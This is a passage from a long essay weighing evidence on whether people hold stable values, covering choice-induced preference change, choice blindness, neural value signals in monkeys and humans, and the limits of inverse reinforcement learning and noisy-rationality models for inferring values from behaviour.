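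One solution is to have some people choose only after rating everything twice. Choosing can't have affected ratings they have already given, so any gap in this group comes from the artefact, and researchers can subtract it. Another is to make the choice meaningless. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one, but the screen showed only strings of nonsense letters. People still gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them.

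Izuma and Murayama combined four studies with suitable controls and found that choice changed preferences by 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 in an earlier review of studies without those controls. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) analysed 43 studies with such controls, covering 2,191 people. They found an effect of 0.40, with a likely range of 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that the estimate was inflated because failed studies went unpublished.

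Choosing therefore does change preferences, though less than psychologists used to think. But the artefact also supports the source view's claim that preferences come first, because it arises only when people already like one item more than their first ratings show. In the group that chose last, people's choices agreed with changes that had already happened in their ratings, so something must have influenced both. That influence lasted at least as long as the session, but this is not evidence that it lasts a lifetime.

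A related effect fared much worse in replication. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* tested 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and found that students' attitudes after writing against their own opinions didn't depend on whether they had a choice about writing. The study it was modelled on had only 30 participants and reported a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations. Students in the replication rated their freedom to refuse at 6.5 out of 9 when they had a choice and 4.4 when they didn't, so it can't have failed because they didn't notice the difference.

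*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, a reanalysis of the same data, compares students by how free they said they felt. Among those who wrote against their opinions, only those who said they felt very free changed their attitudes to match their essays. But the researchers didn't assign these feelings at random. Students who found the opposing case easier to accept may have felt freer for that reason, and may have been more likely to change their minds however free they felt.

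### Values with few reasons behind them

People have lived with their values for longer than with a liking for a poster, so their values might be less open to such influences. Gregory Maio and James Olson tested this in 1998 by asking whether values are truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people seldom hear anyone dispute them. William McGuire had studied truisms in the 1960s, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal, and found that they were easy to shake because people had never needed to defend them.

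Maio and Olson asked some participants to write down why they held certain values and then rate the importance of those values again. Their ratings changed more than those of people who hadn't analysed their reasons. When the researchers first gave people a chance to build arguments for a value, analysing it no longer had this effect. Maio and Olson concluded that people typically agree strongly with their values but have few reasons ready to support them.

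This is hard to reconcile with Watson's definition of values as principles a person would be willing to defend when calm. It fits Millidge's suggestion that children pick up values from approving talk, because they can absorb approval without any arguments. But it doesn't show that the values were absent until Maio and Olson asked about them. Anna may have felt uneasy about lying since she was six and still have no answer when someone asks what is wrong with it. The reasons she then comes up with would be new, and if they seemed weak to her, she might rate honesty lower but feel just as uneasy the next time she lied.

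An answer can also leave out a value that the person holds. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of options, 61.5% chose it. Without a list, only 4.6% gave a similar answer. Johansson and colleagues use these percentages to show how unstable people's priorities are, though they describe the question as one about what mattered most in the respondents' own lives. A simpler explanation is that the list reminded people of something they cared about. It may also have led some to endorse an idea that had never mattered to them, but we can't tell how many from the percentages alone.

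### From jam to honesty

In 1991, the decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views about how much people know of what they want before they are asked. The views run from people having a ready answer to any such question to their having stable values only on a few basic, familiar matters and working out the rest. Someone who holds the second view can accept nearly all the evidence on bets and keyboards. On this view, Anna may value honesty long before anyone asks about it and still have to work out how much commission she would give up to avoid one misleading compliment. Chater goes further and denies that people have deeper values from which to work out such answers.

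Several findings suggest that people are harder to mislead about things they know or care about. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of swaps. People who received false versions of their own answers about misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, detected almost all the changes. In some studies, including *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people were more likely to detect a change if they had a strong attitude to the issue.

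The evidence is mixed. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that personal relevance did not protect against choice blindness, and Strandberg and colleagues found that politically involved people corrected no more of the false answers than others did. But people can be interested in politics without having a firm view on who should run the schools. People's better memory for their own misconduct may also be memory for events, which doesn't show how much they value honesty.

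Even when someone notices that her answer was swapped, this shows only that she remembers what she answered. She could have made that answer up five minutes earlier. To show that the value existed before she was asked, researchers would have to measure it well before the experiment and see whether it still guided people who had accepted a false answer as their own.

Suppose researchers ask several thousand people twice, some months apart, how important honesty is to them. They keep two groups of people who answer consistently, those who rank honesty near the top and those who rank it near the middle. Half a year later, both groups use a tablet to judge dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that his business plan is hopeless. For a random half of each group, the tablet reverses two answers that favoured honesty, and the researchers ask people to explain the reversed answers. These answers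 have to be equally far from the middle of the scale in both groups, because more extreme answers are easier to remember. The researchers also offer a small payment for every recording error people report, so that nobody stays silent out of politeness.

Two weeks later, a company with no visible link to the study overpays each participant by £5, and the researchers record who mentions it. If how people ranked honesty months earlier reflects something that guides their conduct, those who ranked it near the top should return the money more often, even if they accepted the false answers. If people build their values from what they believe they have said, accepting the false answers should make them keep the money more often, however they ranked honesty before. A third possibility is that the false answers affect only people who ranked honesty near the middle, which would suggest that values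 exist in advance mainly where people care about them. This seems the most likely result on present evidence.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the reversals cut the share of people who return the money from 70% to 60% in the middle group and have no effect in the top group. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in effect, the researchers would need about 700 people in each of the four combinations of group and treatment. They should compare everyone who received reversals, including those who noticed them, with everyone who didn't, because people who accept a false answer may have been less committed to honesty from the start.

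Returning the money might also be a separate habit that a conversation about business plans would not affect. The researchers could check by asking participants, on another day, to comment on a stranger's hopeless plan. If the reversals made people less candid about the plan but no less likely to return the money, that would support the view that honesty consists of several learned parts.

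## Does the brain hold a single scale of value?

If an overpaid volunteer mentions the £5, that is only indirect evidence that she valued honesty beforehand. Recordings from her brain might be more direct evidence. The source view, as Turchin words it, is that a single stable source of choices exists somewhere in the brain. Many neuroscientists think that the brain compares different kinds of goods, such as food, money and company, on one common scale of value. If they are right, this scale is an obvious place to look for the source.

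### Worth at the moment and importance in general

Neuroscientists use "value" to mean how much an option is worth to someone at the moment. The definition in the glossary of *Representations of Value in the Brain* covers everything that makes a reward more or less desirable, such as its size, the chance of getting it, the delay and the effort. A glass of water has a high value in this sense for a thirsty woman and very little once she has drunk three. Drinking them doesn't change her values in Schwartz's sense, such as honesty or security, so "worth" is a clearer name for what neuroscientists study.

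A person's values could affect the worth of her options by determining how much each feature of an option counts. In a simple model, the worth to Anna of a remark about a client's tiles is

worth = (a × honesty of the remark) + (b × likely commission) + (c × pleasure it gives the client)

Here a, b and c are weights, and a common scale would hold only the total. If honesty is one of Anna's values, a should be large and stay large whether she is filling in a tax return or counting her change. Finding the total in the brain therefore wouldn't show that the weights are steady, and most of the research is about the total.

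### An exchange rate for juice

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single neurons while macaque monkeys chose between juices. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains that a monkey may prefer grape juice but still take apple juice if there is enough of it. If the monkey takes each about half the time when offered one unit of grape or three of apple, a unit of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey.

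Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, fired at about the same rate whether the monkey chose six units of apple juice or two of grape. The monkey valued one unit of grape juice as much as three of apple, so the two options were worth the same to it. Neurons that tracked volume would have responded more to the apple juice, and neurons that tracked taste would have responded differently to the two juices, whatever the amounts.

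*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. One group responds to the value of a particular juice on offer, another to the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and the third to which juice it chooses. The neurons responded the same way whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so they weren't just preparing an eye movement. Other experiments added delay, effort and risk. In another, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and neurons in the same area tracked the value of this trade.

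Padoa-Schioppa and Assad later added a third juice and found that the response to juice B was the same whether the alternative was A or C. If each juice has a value that doesn't depend on the alternative, a monkey that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, apart from random slips.

### The same areas for money and food

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so they mostly use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 such studies covering 3,857 participants. Some areas responded to both very good and very bad outcomes, which suggests they track arousal more than worth. But activity mostly rose with worth in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, and in the front of the ventral striatum, deeper in the brain.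 This held for money and for rewards such as juice, and both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome.

This is good evidence that the same regions respond to different kinds of reward, but weaker evidence for a single scale. Bartra and colleagues counted how many studies reported a peak of activity within 10 mm of each point in the brain, so two neighbouring groups of neurons, one for money and one for food, could look like one area. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review that questions the idea of a common scale, cites more direct evidence for one. When people traded money for the chance to look at attractive faces, activity in part of this region tracked the exchange rate between the two.

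Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Economic value in the Brain* that combining very different tasks could also distort the map, so they limited their analysis to 24 studies that used the same kind of auction. Participants bid for an item, and a random draw sets the price. They buy at that price if their bid is at least as high, so their best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. Activity in the ventral striatum again rose with people's bids, but so did activity in areas towards the side of the frontal lobe.

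The human and monkey results also don't match perfectly. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai acknowledge that human imaging studies often find the value signal nearer the middle of the brain than the neurons recorded in monkeys, in a region with few connections to the area containing those neurons.

### Damaging and stimulating the scale

A brain signal can track value without affecting choice. One way to test whether it affects choice is to study people with damage in this part of the brain. In 2007, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that people with ventromedial damage were less consistent than others in simple preferences, such as which of two foods they liked more. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a later study in which patients with orbitofrontal damage chose between combinations of foods. The patients made circular choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) more often than healthy people did.

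Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that such damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare worth. The result doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Someone who chose at random between each pair of three foods would make circular choices a quarter of the time, because two of the eight equally likely patterns are circular. Patients who had completely lost the scale, and had no other way to choose, should come close to that figure. If they only do worse than healthy people, their scale may still work but have become noisier. Monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex kept their basic food preferences, so they evidently had some other way to choose.

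Electrical stimulation gives better evidence about causes. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and others published two experiments on monkeys choosing between drinks that ranged from lemonade to salted water. According to *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (Bhandari, 2020), a low current made the neurons for both drinks fire faster, which made both drinks more appealing. But one drink's value rose more than the other's, and the researchers could predict which.

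The prediction relies on how these neurons adjust to the range of worth on offer. Suppose their firing always runs from 0 to 20 spikes a second, however wide that range is in a session. If the lemonade varies in worth from 0 to 10, each unit of worth adds 2 spikes a second. If the tea varies only from 0 to 4, each unit adds 5. A current that adds 2 spikes a second to both groups of neurons therefore makes lemonade seem worth 1 unit more and tea only 0.4 units more, so the current should favour the drink with the wider range.

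Across 96 sessions, the size of the bias correlated with the difference in range, with a coefficient of about 0.34 or more. The correlation is modest, but few rival explanations would predict such a specific pattern. For example, a current that merely distracted the monkeys should have the same effect whatever the range. In 33 cases, the researchers also ran two sessions in a row, keeping the drinks and the electrode's position the same and changing only the amounts. The bias usually moved in the predicted direction.

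Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, used much weaker currents to find out whether this area also compares the two drinks. They described each monkey's choices with a curve. If *q* is the number of units of apple juice on offer against one unit of grape, the chance of choosing apple is

Φ(η × ln(*q*/ρ))

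Here ρ is the exchange rate and η measures how consistently the monkey follows it. Φ turns a score into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 1 gives 84%. The chances below use an exchange rate of 3 and invented values for η.

| Apple units against one of grape | Chance of apple, η = 4 | Chance of apple, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 21% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 88% | 72% |
| 6 | over 99% | 92% |

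The monkeys saw one drink and then the other. A weak current during the second offer lowered η but did not change the exchange rate, as in the right-hand column. The same current during the first offer did not have this effect. A monkey can't compare two drinks until it has seen both, so Ballesta and colleagues infer that the current disrupted the comparison rather than the value the monkey assigned to either drink. The monkeys responded as quickly as before and made no more errors in carrying out the task, which is evidence that they were still paying attention.

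Studies in rodents disagree about whether these choices depend on the orbitofrontal cortex. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the inner part of the area in rats and found that the rats traded foods as before. The same group had earlier found this for the outer part. But when Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off part of the area in mice, the animals' exchange rates became erratic. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the striatum to make these choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, offer a possible explanation for the disagreement.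 They argue that animals don't need the area for options whose worth they have directly experienced, and that it mainly represents how a task works, which helps an animal predict outcomes.

The monkey experiments are still strong evidence that neurons that track worth help monkeys choose between drinks. Bhandari quotes Padoa-Schioppa as saying that the same circuit probably serves decisions about careers and marriage. That is a large extrapolation from monkeys that chose between juices several hundred times in a session.

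### Signals that only look like worth

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with worth, but they doubt that these neurons represent worth. In many experiments, an animal sees only a few options, so neurons that merely identified the options could seem to track worth. If a neuron fired at a different, arbitrary rate for each of three options, its firing would increase with worth one time in six and decrease with worth one time in six. In recordings, some orbitofrontal neurons do fire more as worth increases, others fire less, and most do neither.

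This objection is weaker against the juice experiments, which also varied the amounts. For the objection to hold, a neuron would have to respond by coincidence the same way to two units of grape juice as to six of apple, and do the same for other pairs in that one-to-three ratio.

Another objection is that many of these neurons respond to how an option compares with the alternatives. In an early study, neurons responded weakly to an option paired with a better one and strongly to the same option paired with a worse one. Hayden and Niv argue that such a signal comes after a comparison, so it can't be what the brain compares. Padoa-Schioppa attributes the pattern to the neurons adjusting to the range on offer, as in the lemonade example. Their responses can still measure value if the brain takes the range into account. It seems to do so, because *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic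 decisions* reports that changing the range of amounts on offer didn't change which juices monkeys preferred.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent worth on a common scale, two new offers of 0.1 ml of juice together should produce the same response as a single offer of 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tried this. The response should also stay the same when researchers change a preference without changing what the option is worth, for instance by drawing attention to it. In experiments, activity in these areas did change. But a defender of the common scale can reply that paying attention to a snack makes it worth more to people, and no independent measure of worth exists to check this. In most experiments, Hayden and Niv write, worth is "definitionally a summary of aggregated choice behavior", so anything that influences choices will correlate with it. The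 summary view's objection about Anna's honesty therefore also applies to worth as neuroscientists measure it.

### Choosing by comparison alone

A brain could also choose without working out what anything is worth. In a 2011 article, *Does the brain calculate value?*, Ivo Vlaev, Nick Chater and colleagues distinguished three kinds of theory. In the first, the brain assigns each option a value and then compares the values. In the second, it works out an option's value only by comparing it with other options. In the third, it compares options without ever computing their value.

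Lichtenstein and Slovic's two bets show how the third kind works. Someone might first compare the worst outcomes, which are losses of $1 and $1.50. These are close, so she compares the chances of the worst outcome, which are 1 in 36 for the safe bet and 25 in 36 for the long shot. That difference is large, so she takes the safe bet without considering the $16 prize. If she is asked to price the bets, she has no value to look up and has to use another method, which may favour the long shot.

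Comparison alone can also produce an exchange rate. A monkey might follow the rule "take apple if there is more than three times as much". But it would need a separate rule for every pair of options, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Ballesta's monkeys chose among 11 drinks, which make 55 pairs, while a common scale needs only 10 exchange rates to fix all the others. Separate rules could also contradict one another. If one unit of grape is worth three of apple, and one of apple is worth two of tea, then on a common scale one of grape must be worth six of tea. Separate rules wouldn't guarantee this. In the experiment with three juices, the monkeys' exchange rates were roughly consistent in this way. A common scale explains that more simply than separate rules do, at least for juices.

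### Learning what to do, not what it is worth

Hayden and Niv think that brains often learn directly which action to take. They describe a kind of learning program with two parts. The critic learns to predict how much reward a situation will bring. The actor stores a strength for each action, which rises when the action brings more reward than the critic predicted and falls when it brings less.

Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and the critic predicts 2. The third action brings one drop more than predicted, so it gets stronger, and the first brings one drop less, so it gets weaker. As the program improves, the critic's prediction rises towards 3, so the second action also falls short and gets weaker. The strengths may end up at 0, 0, 1 and 0. The program now gets as much juice as it can, but the actor's strengths don't show that the second action brings twice as much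 juice as the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

People sometimes seem to choose without having learned what each option is worth. In an experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options won money more often and, separately, which of two others lost money less often. They then chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. They tended to pick the one that lost money, which had been the right choice in its original pair, over the one that had been the wrong choice in its pair. If they had learned what each option was worth, they should have picked the one that sometimes won.

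This counts against a scale with a fixed zero, but people might still compute worth relative to what they expect in each setting. The critic's sum also requires a common scale, because a brain can't register that grape juice was better than expected, when the last ten rewards were apple juice, without putting the two on one scale. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that such programs depend on a common scale of reward in this sense, though not a consistent one. Their alternative removes the scale from the moment of choice but keeps something like it in learning.

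### Reflexes, habits and goals

Animals also sometimes seem to act without judging what the action is worth. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger put hungry chicks in front of a food bowl that retreated twice as fast as they approached and came closer when they walked away. The chicks kept running after it. Approaching food is close to a reflex, and the chicks didn't learn to do the opposite even though they were hungry.

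Habits are different because animals learn them. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made the sugar repulsive by pairing it with a drug that made them ill. Moderately trained rats then pressed less, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the sugar. Rats with far more training kept pressing much as before, although they no longer wanted the sugar. Later studies found that damage to one part of the striatum stopped well-trained rats from acting out of habit, while damage to another part made less-trained rats act as if by habit.

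These results are the best evidence against the claim that one system produces all choices. The evidence is weaker for people, since Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that extra training had failed to create habits in five experiments with human participants. But if Anna's compliments have become a habit, she may praise tiles on a day when she cares about neither the commission nor the client's pleasure, and even a perfect measurement of her common scale of value would not predict that praise.

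Recordings from across the brain also make a single location for value less likely. In 2025, the International Brain Laboratory published recordings of more than 600,000 neurons in 279 areas of the mouse brain, which showed widespread responses to reward. However, the mice were rewarded with water for judging where a pattern appeared on a screen, so the study didn't test how they compare different kinds of goods. Orbitofrontal neurons could still make such comparisons while much of the brain responds to the result.

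### A cue that changes sign

Sotala and critics of shard theory have used rats' appetite for salt to show that past reward can't explain every desire. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested how quickly the appetite appears. Whenever one lever came out of the wall, rats received a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea, and whenever another came out, they received sugar. The rats approached the sugar lever and learned to turn away from the salt one.

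The researchers then used drugs to drain sodium from the rats' bodies. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats had no salt to taste, but they went straight to the lever and sniffed and nibbled it, much as they did with the sugar lever. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that the appetite appears even in animals that have never been short of it before. The rats therefore can't have learned beforehand that salt is good when they are short of sodium.

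The rat must have stored what the lever predicts and worked out how attractive that was from the current state of its body. If its brain had stored only the lever's worth, say as −5, that number would have needed new experience to change, and the rat had none. A stronger appetite that multiplied the number would have made the lever even less attractive, since twice −5 is −10. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that the attractiveness of a learned cue depends on the animal's internal state.

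Adams's well-trained rats failed to adjust to a change they had experienced, while Robinson and Berridge's rats adjusted at once to one they had not. It is hard to see how a single set of stored values could explain both results. The salt result is compatible with a common scale, but only if the brain calculates values on that scale as it needs them. No known bodily shortage would reverse Anna's feelings about lying, so the result may not extend to values like honesty.

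### Values that people refuse to sell

Very few studies have looked in the brain for values in Schwartz's sense. In 2012, Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned 32 American adults as they read statements about themselves, from "You are a tea drinker" to positions on abortion, and chose between each statement and its opposite. Afterwards, participants could earn up to $100 for signing the opposite of a statement they had chosen, or refuse to put that statement up for sale. The researchers treated statements that people refused to sell as sacred values.

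When people had read these statements in the scanner, they had shown more activity in areas that researchers associate with judging right and wrong and with recalling rules, but not in areas associated with reward. Berns and colleagues concluded that people apply sacred values as rules, without weighing costs and benefits. This fits Bratman's account, in which a person may have a policy of giving some considerations no weight. If Anna's honesty worked this way, she would not weigh it against a commission, however large.

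But an auction that stops at $100 can't distinguish someone who would never sell from someone who would sell for $500. The scans also took place before anyone mentioned a price, so they don't show what happened in people's brains when they turned the money down. And the areas that responded have several functions, so activity in them is only a clue that people were consulting a rule.

In another 2012 study, Tobias Brosch and colleagues compared the two senses of "value". When people judged what objects were worth, activity increased in the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, as in earlier work. When they judged how important Schwartz's values were to them, it increased mainly in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in thinking about oneself and a part of the striatum involved in selecting actions. The common scale and a person's values therefore don't seem to be the same thing in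 the brain. However, being asked what matters to you is bound to make you think about yourself, and participants weren't acting on their values.

In a 2011 study by the same group, people in a scanner could keep money or donate it. Those who rated self-interested values as more important showed a stronger response in the ventral striatum when they kept the money. We would expect this if a person's values help to set how much her options are worth to her, although the correlation doesn't show whether the values or the brain response came first.

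### Where many inputs meet

Research on dieting shows more clearly how a general value such as health could affect how much a particular option is worth to someone. In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters who were choosing between foods that they had rated for taste and healthiness. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected both taste and health in dieters who resisted tasty but unhealthy food, but only taste in those who gave in. Both groups seemed to use the same scale, but only those who resisted gave weight to health. Two years later, Hare and colleagues found that asking people to consider healthiness led them to choose healthier food and increased the influence of health on activity in the same area.

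If there is a common scale, it seems to combine many inputs. Suppose that returning excess change is worth 6 to both Anna and Piotr, and keeping it is worth 3. Anna's 6 is 5 for honesty and 1 for fear of the cameras, while Piotr's is 1 for honesty and 5 for fear. A neuroscientist who could read the scale exactly would see the same totals and miss the difference in what they value, which lies in the inputs. In a shop without cameras, Anna's total falls to 5 and she still returns the money, while Piotr's falls to 1 and he keeps it.

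A common scale is therefore compatible with every view of values. It is still unclear whether the weights are steady, as the source view requires. The second dieting study suggests that a single instruction can change them, at least for a few minutes, which fits the distinction between value traits and value states. To find out whether they return to the same level, researchers would have to estimate how much weight the same people give honesty in several settings, and again years later. If the weights were much the same across settings and years, people would have a lasting source of choices, though it would be spread over whatever connects their memories, habits and perceptions to the scale. If each setting had its own lasting weights, that would favour the view that values are many learned parts.

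## Can a machine recover values from behaviour?

Most programs for learning what people value infer it from records of what people do, rather than from brain scans. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Ng and Russell (2000) formally introduced as a problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

### From actions to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning divides a person's surroundings into states. In each state the person can take certain actions, which lead to other states, and each state has a reward, a number for how good it is to be there. The method assumes that the person's behaviour is the best possible and looks for rewards that would make it so, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the rewards and looks for the best way to behave.

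Suppose Anna counts her change at the shop door and finds £5 too much. She can leave, or she can go back, queue again and return the money. Rewards that come a step later count for a little less, and a number called the discount, here 0.9, sets how much less. Going back is best if

R(queue) + 0.9 × R(outside without the money) ≥ R(outside with the money)

Anna always goes back. With invented numbers, at least four sets of rewards fit.

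| What Anna might want | Queue | Outside without the money | Outside with the money | Total for going back | Total for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be honest | −1 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| To avoid trouble over the cameras | −1 | 0 | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| To chat in the queue | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row fits any behaviour, because if every state has a reward of zero, all behaviour is equally good. Ng and Russell saw it as a key difficulty that many rewards fit the same behaviour. They suggested choosing the reward under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the row of zeros, but it doesn't reveal what Anna wants. If rewards have to lie between −10 and 10, the widest margin comes from giving 10 to both the queue and being outside without the money, and −10 to being outside with it, which would mean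 that Anna values queueing as much as a clear conscience.

Rewards can also differ at every step and still recommend the same behaviour. Suppose we add a bonus Φ whenever Anna arrives in a state and take it back when she leaves:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Here γ is the discount factor. The bonuses cancel, leaving only a term for her starting state, which her actions can't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour can never distinguish between rewards related in this way, even if the person fits the assumed model perfectly.

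Beliefs add another unknown. Anna may go back because she values honesty, or because she wrongly believes that the shop checks its tills every night and will trace the £5 to her. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine a person's rewards, beliefs and how much they discount the future. Researchers can sometimes infer a person's beliefs by treating the reward as known, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, but they can't do this for the value Anna places on honesty.

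Watching Anna in more places helps. If she still returns the money in a shop with no cameras and no queue, she isn't doing it out of fear or for the conversation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that combining observations from several environments narrows down the possible rewards. But the argument works only if Anna does what is best for her in every shop.

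Some uses of the method don't require the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a program can learn to perform about as well as an expert, by the expert's own standards, without identifying those standards. A program could ignore Anna's reasons if it only had to return excess change as she does, but it would need them to help her with something she has never done or does badly.

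### Wanting badly or choosing badly

Nobody always does what is best for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a program can infer about someone whose rationality is unknown. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward and a planner, the rule by which a person turns what he wants into actions, with all his errors and habits. If *R* is the reward, *p* the planner and π the behaviour, then

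p(R) = π

Suppose that every evening Piotr can practise the guitar (A) or watch television (B), and he always watches television. Three pairs of planner and reward could each produce this behaviour.

| What Piotr wants | Reward for guitar | Reward for television | Planner | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 0 | 1 | takes the better option | record his programmes |
| Guitar practice | 1 | 0 | takes the worse option | hide the remote control and put the guitar on the sofa |
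| Neither | 0 | 0 | takes television from habit | leave both alone, or find out whether he would enjoy something else |

A helper that acts on the wrong row can do harm. If Piotr wants to watch television, hiding the remote control takes away what he enjoys. If he wants to practise, recording his programmes makes it harder for him to stop. Compromise doesn't remove the risk. A helper that promotes the guitar on half the evenings loses 0.5 an evening on average whichever he wants, half of what it would lose by always promoting the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind, that whatever a helper does, there is some possible reward under which its action is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

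More observation can't settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already has a complete description of what Piotr would do in every possible situation, and they show that any reward is still compatible with his behaviour. They prove this in one step, by pairing the reward with a planner that produces exactly what Piotr does, whatever the reward is. The third row of the table shows such a planner.

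### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a program designed to select simple explanations wouldn't rule out a planner that always takes the worse option, even though such a planner seems far-fetched. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

Suppose a complete description of everything Piotr would ever do takes a million bits. Any planner and reward that produce this behaviour must take at least about a million bits, since we could run them to get the description back. Three odd planner-reward pairs come close to this minimum, because each needs only a few instructions beyond the description itself. In one, Piotr wants exactly what he does at every moment, including dropping his cup, and always chooses perfectly. In another, he wants the reverse of everything he does and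 always chooses as badly as possible. In the last, he wants nothing and behaves as he does anyway.

A sensible account of Piotr also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how serious they are. For instance, if an irrelevant number changes what people offer for a keyboard, the account has to specify how much of Piotr's offer came from the number and how much from wanting the keyboard. The description of his behaviour doesn't contain this information, so adding it makes the account longer.

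Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd pairs are close to the shortest if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, on the grounds that people disagree about what counts as irrational. But even if the conjecture is wrong, choosing the shortest description doesn't solve the problem. Any sensible account can be changed by reversing the reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This leaves Piotr's behaviour the same and adds a few bits at most to the description. A preference for short descriptions therefore can't distinguish a man who loves his children and makes occasional mistakes from one who hates them and almost always fails to act on it.

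Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the odd pairs are still among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out all three odd pairs, but we could get around that by using one of them for half of Piotr's life and another for the rest.

### Assuming how people go wrong

The usual repair is to fix the planner in advance. Most researchers assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they make mistakes at random and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. For two options, the probability of choosing B is

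P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(B) − R(A))))

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the option that is better for them. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the better option.

Suppose Piotr watches television on nine evenings out of ten. Under the formula, β × (R(B) − R(A)) must then be about 2.2. If β is 1, television is worth 2.2 more to him than practising. If β is 2, it is worth 1.1 more. If β were −1, practising would be worth 2.2 more and he would usually choose the worse option. The conclusion that he prefers television therefore depends on assuming that β is positive, and his choices are no evidence for that assumption over a negative β.

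Random mistakes cancel out over many choices, but systematic ones don't. Sotala's three-year-olds, for example, pointed at the tray with more treats and so received fewer. If a child does this eight times out of ten, watching her another hundred times would only strengthen the program's inference that she wants fewer treats.

The same formula is often used to train language models on people's comparisons of answers. Usually β is the same for every comparison. If people tend to prefer longer answers even when they are no better, the program will learn to reward length. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β from one comparison to another, so that choices probably affected by a bias have less influence on the reward. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which preferences are biases and which have a good reason behind them, as when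 a reader may like long answers because they explain more.

Another approach is to study the mistakes people make in tasks where we know what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a program on behaviour in tasks with known rewards, so that it can infer the reward in new tasks. For example, we could ask volunteers to find the shortest way through a maze and record their wrong turns. But people may fail at friendship or honesty in different ways than they fail at mazes, and we can't set their goals in friendship or honesty.

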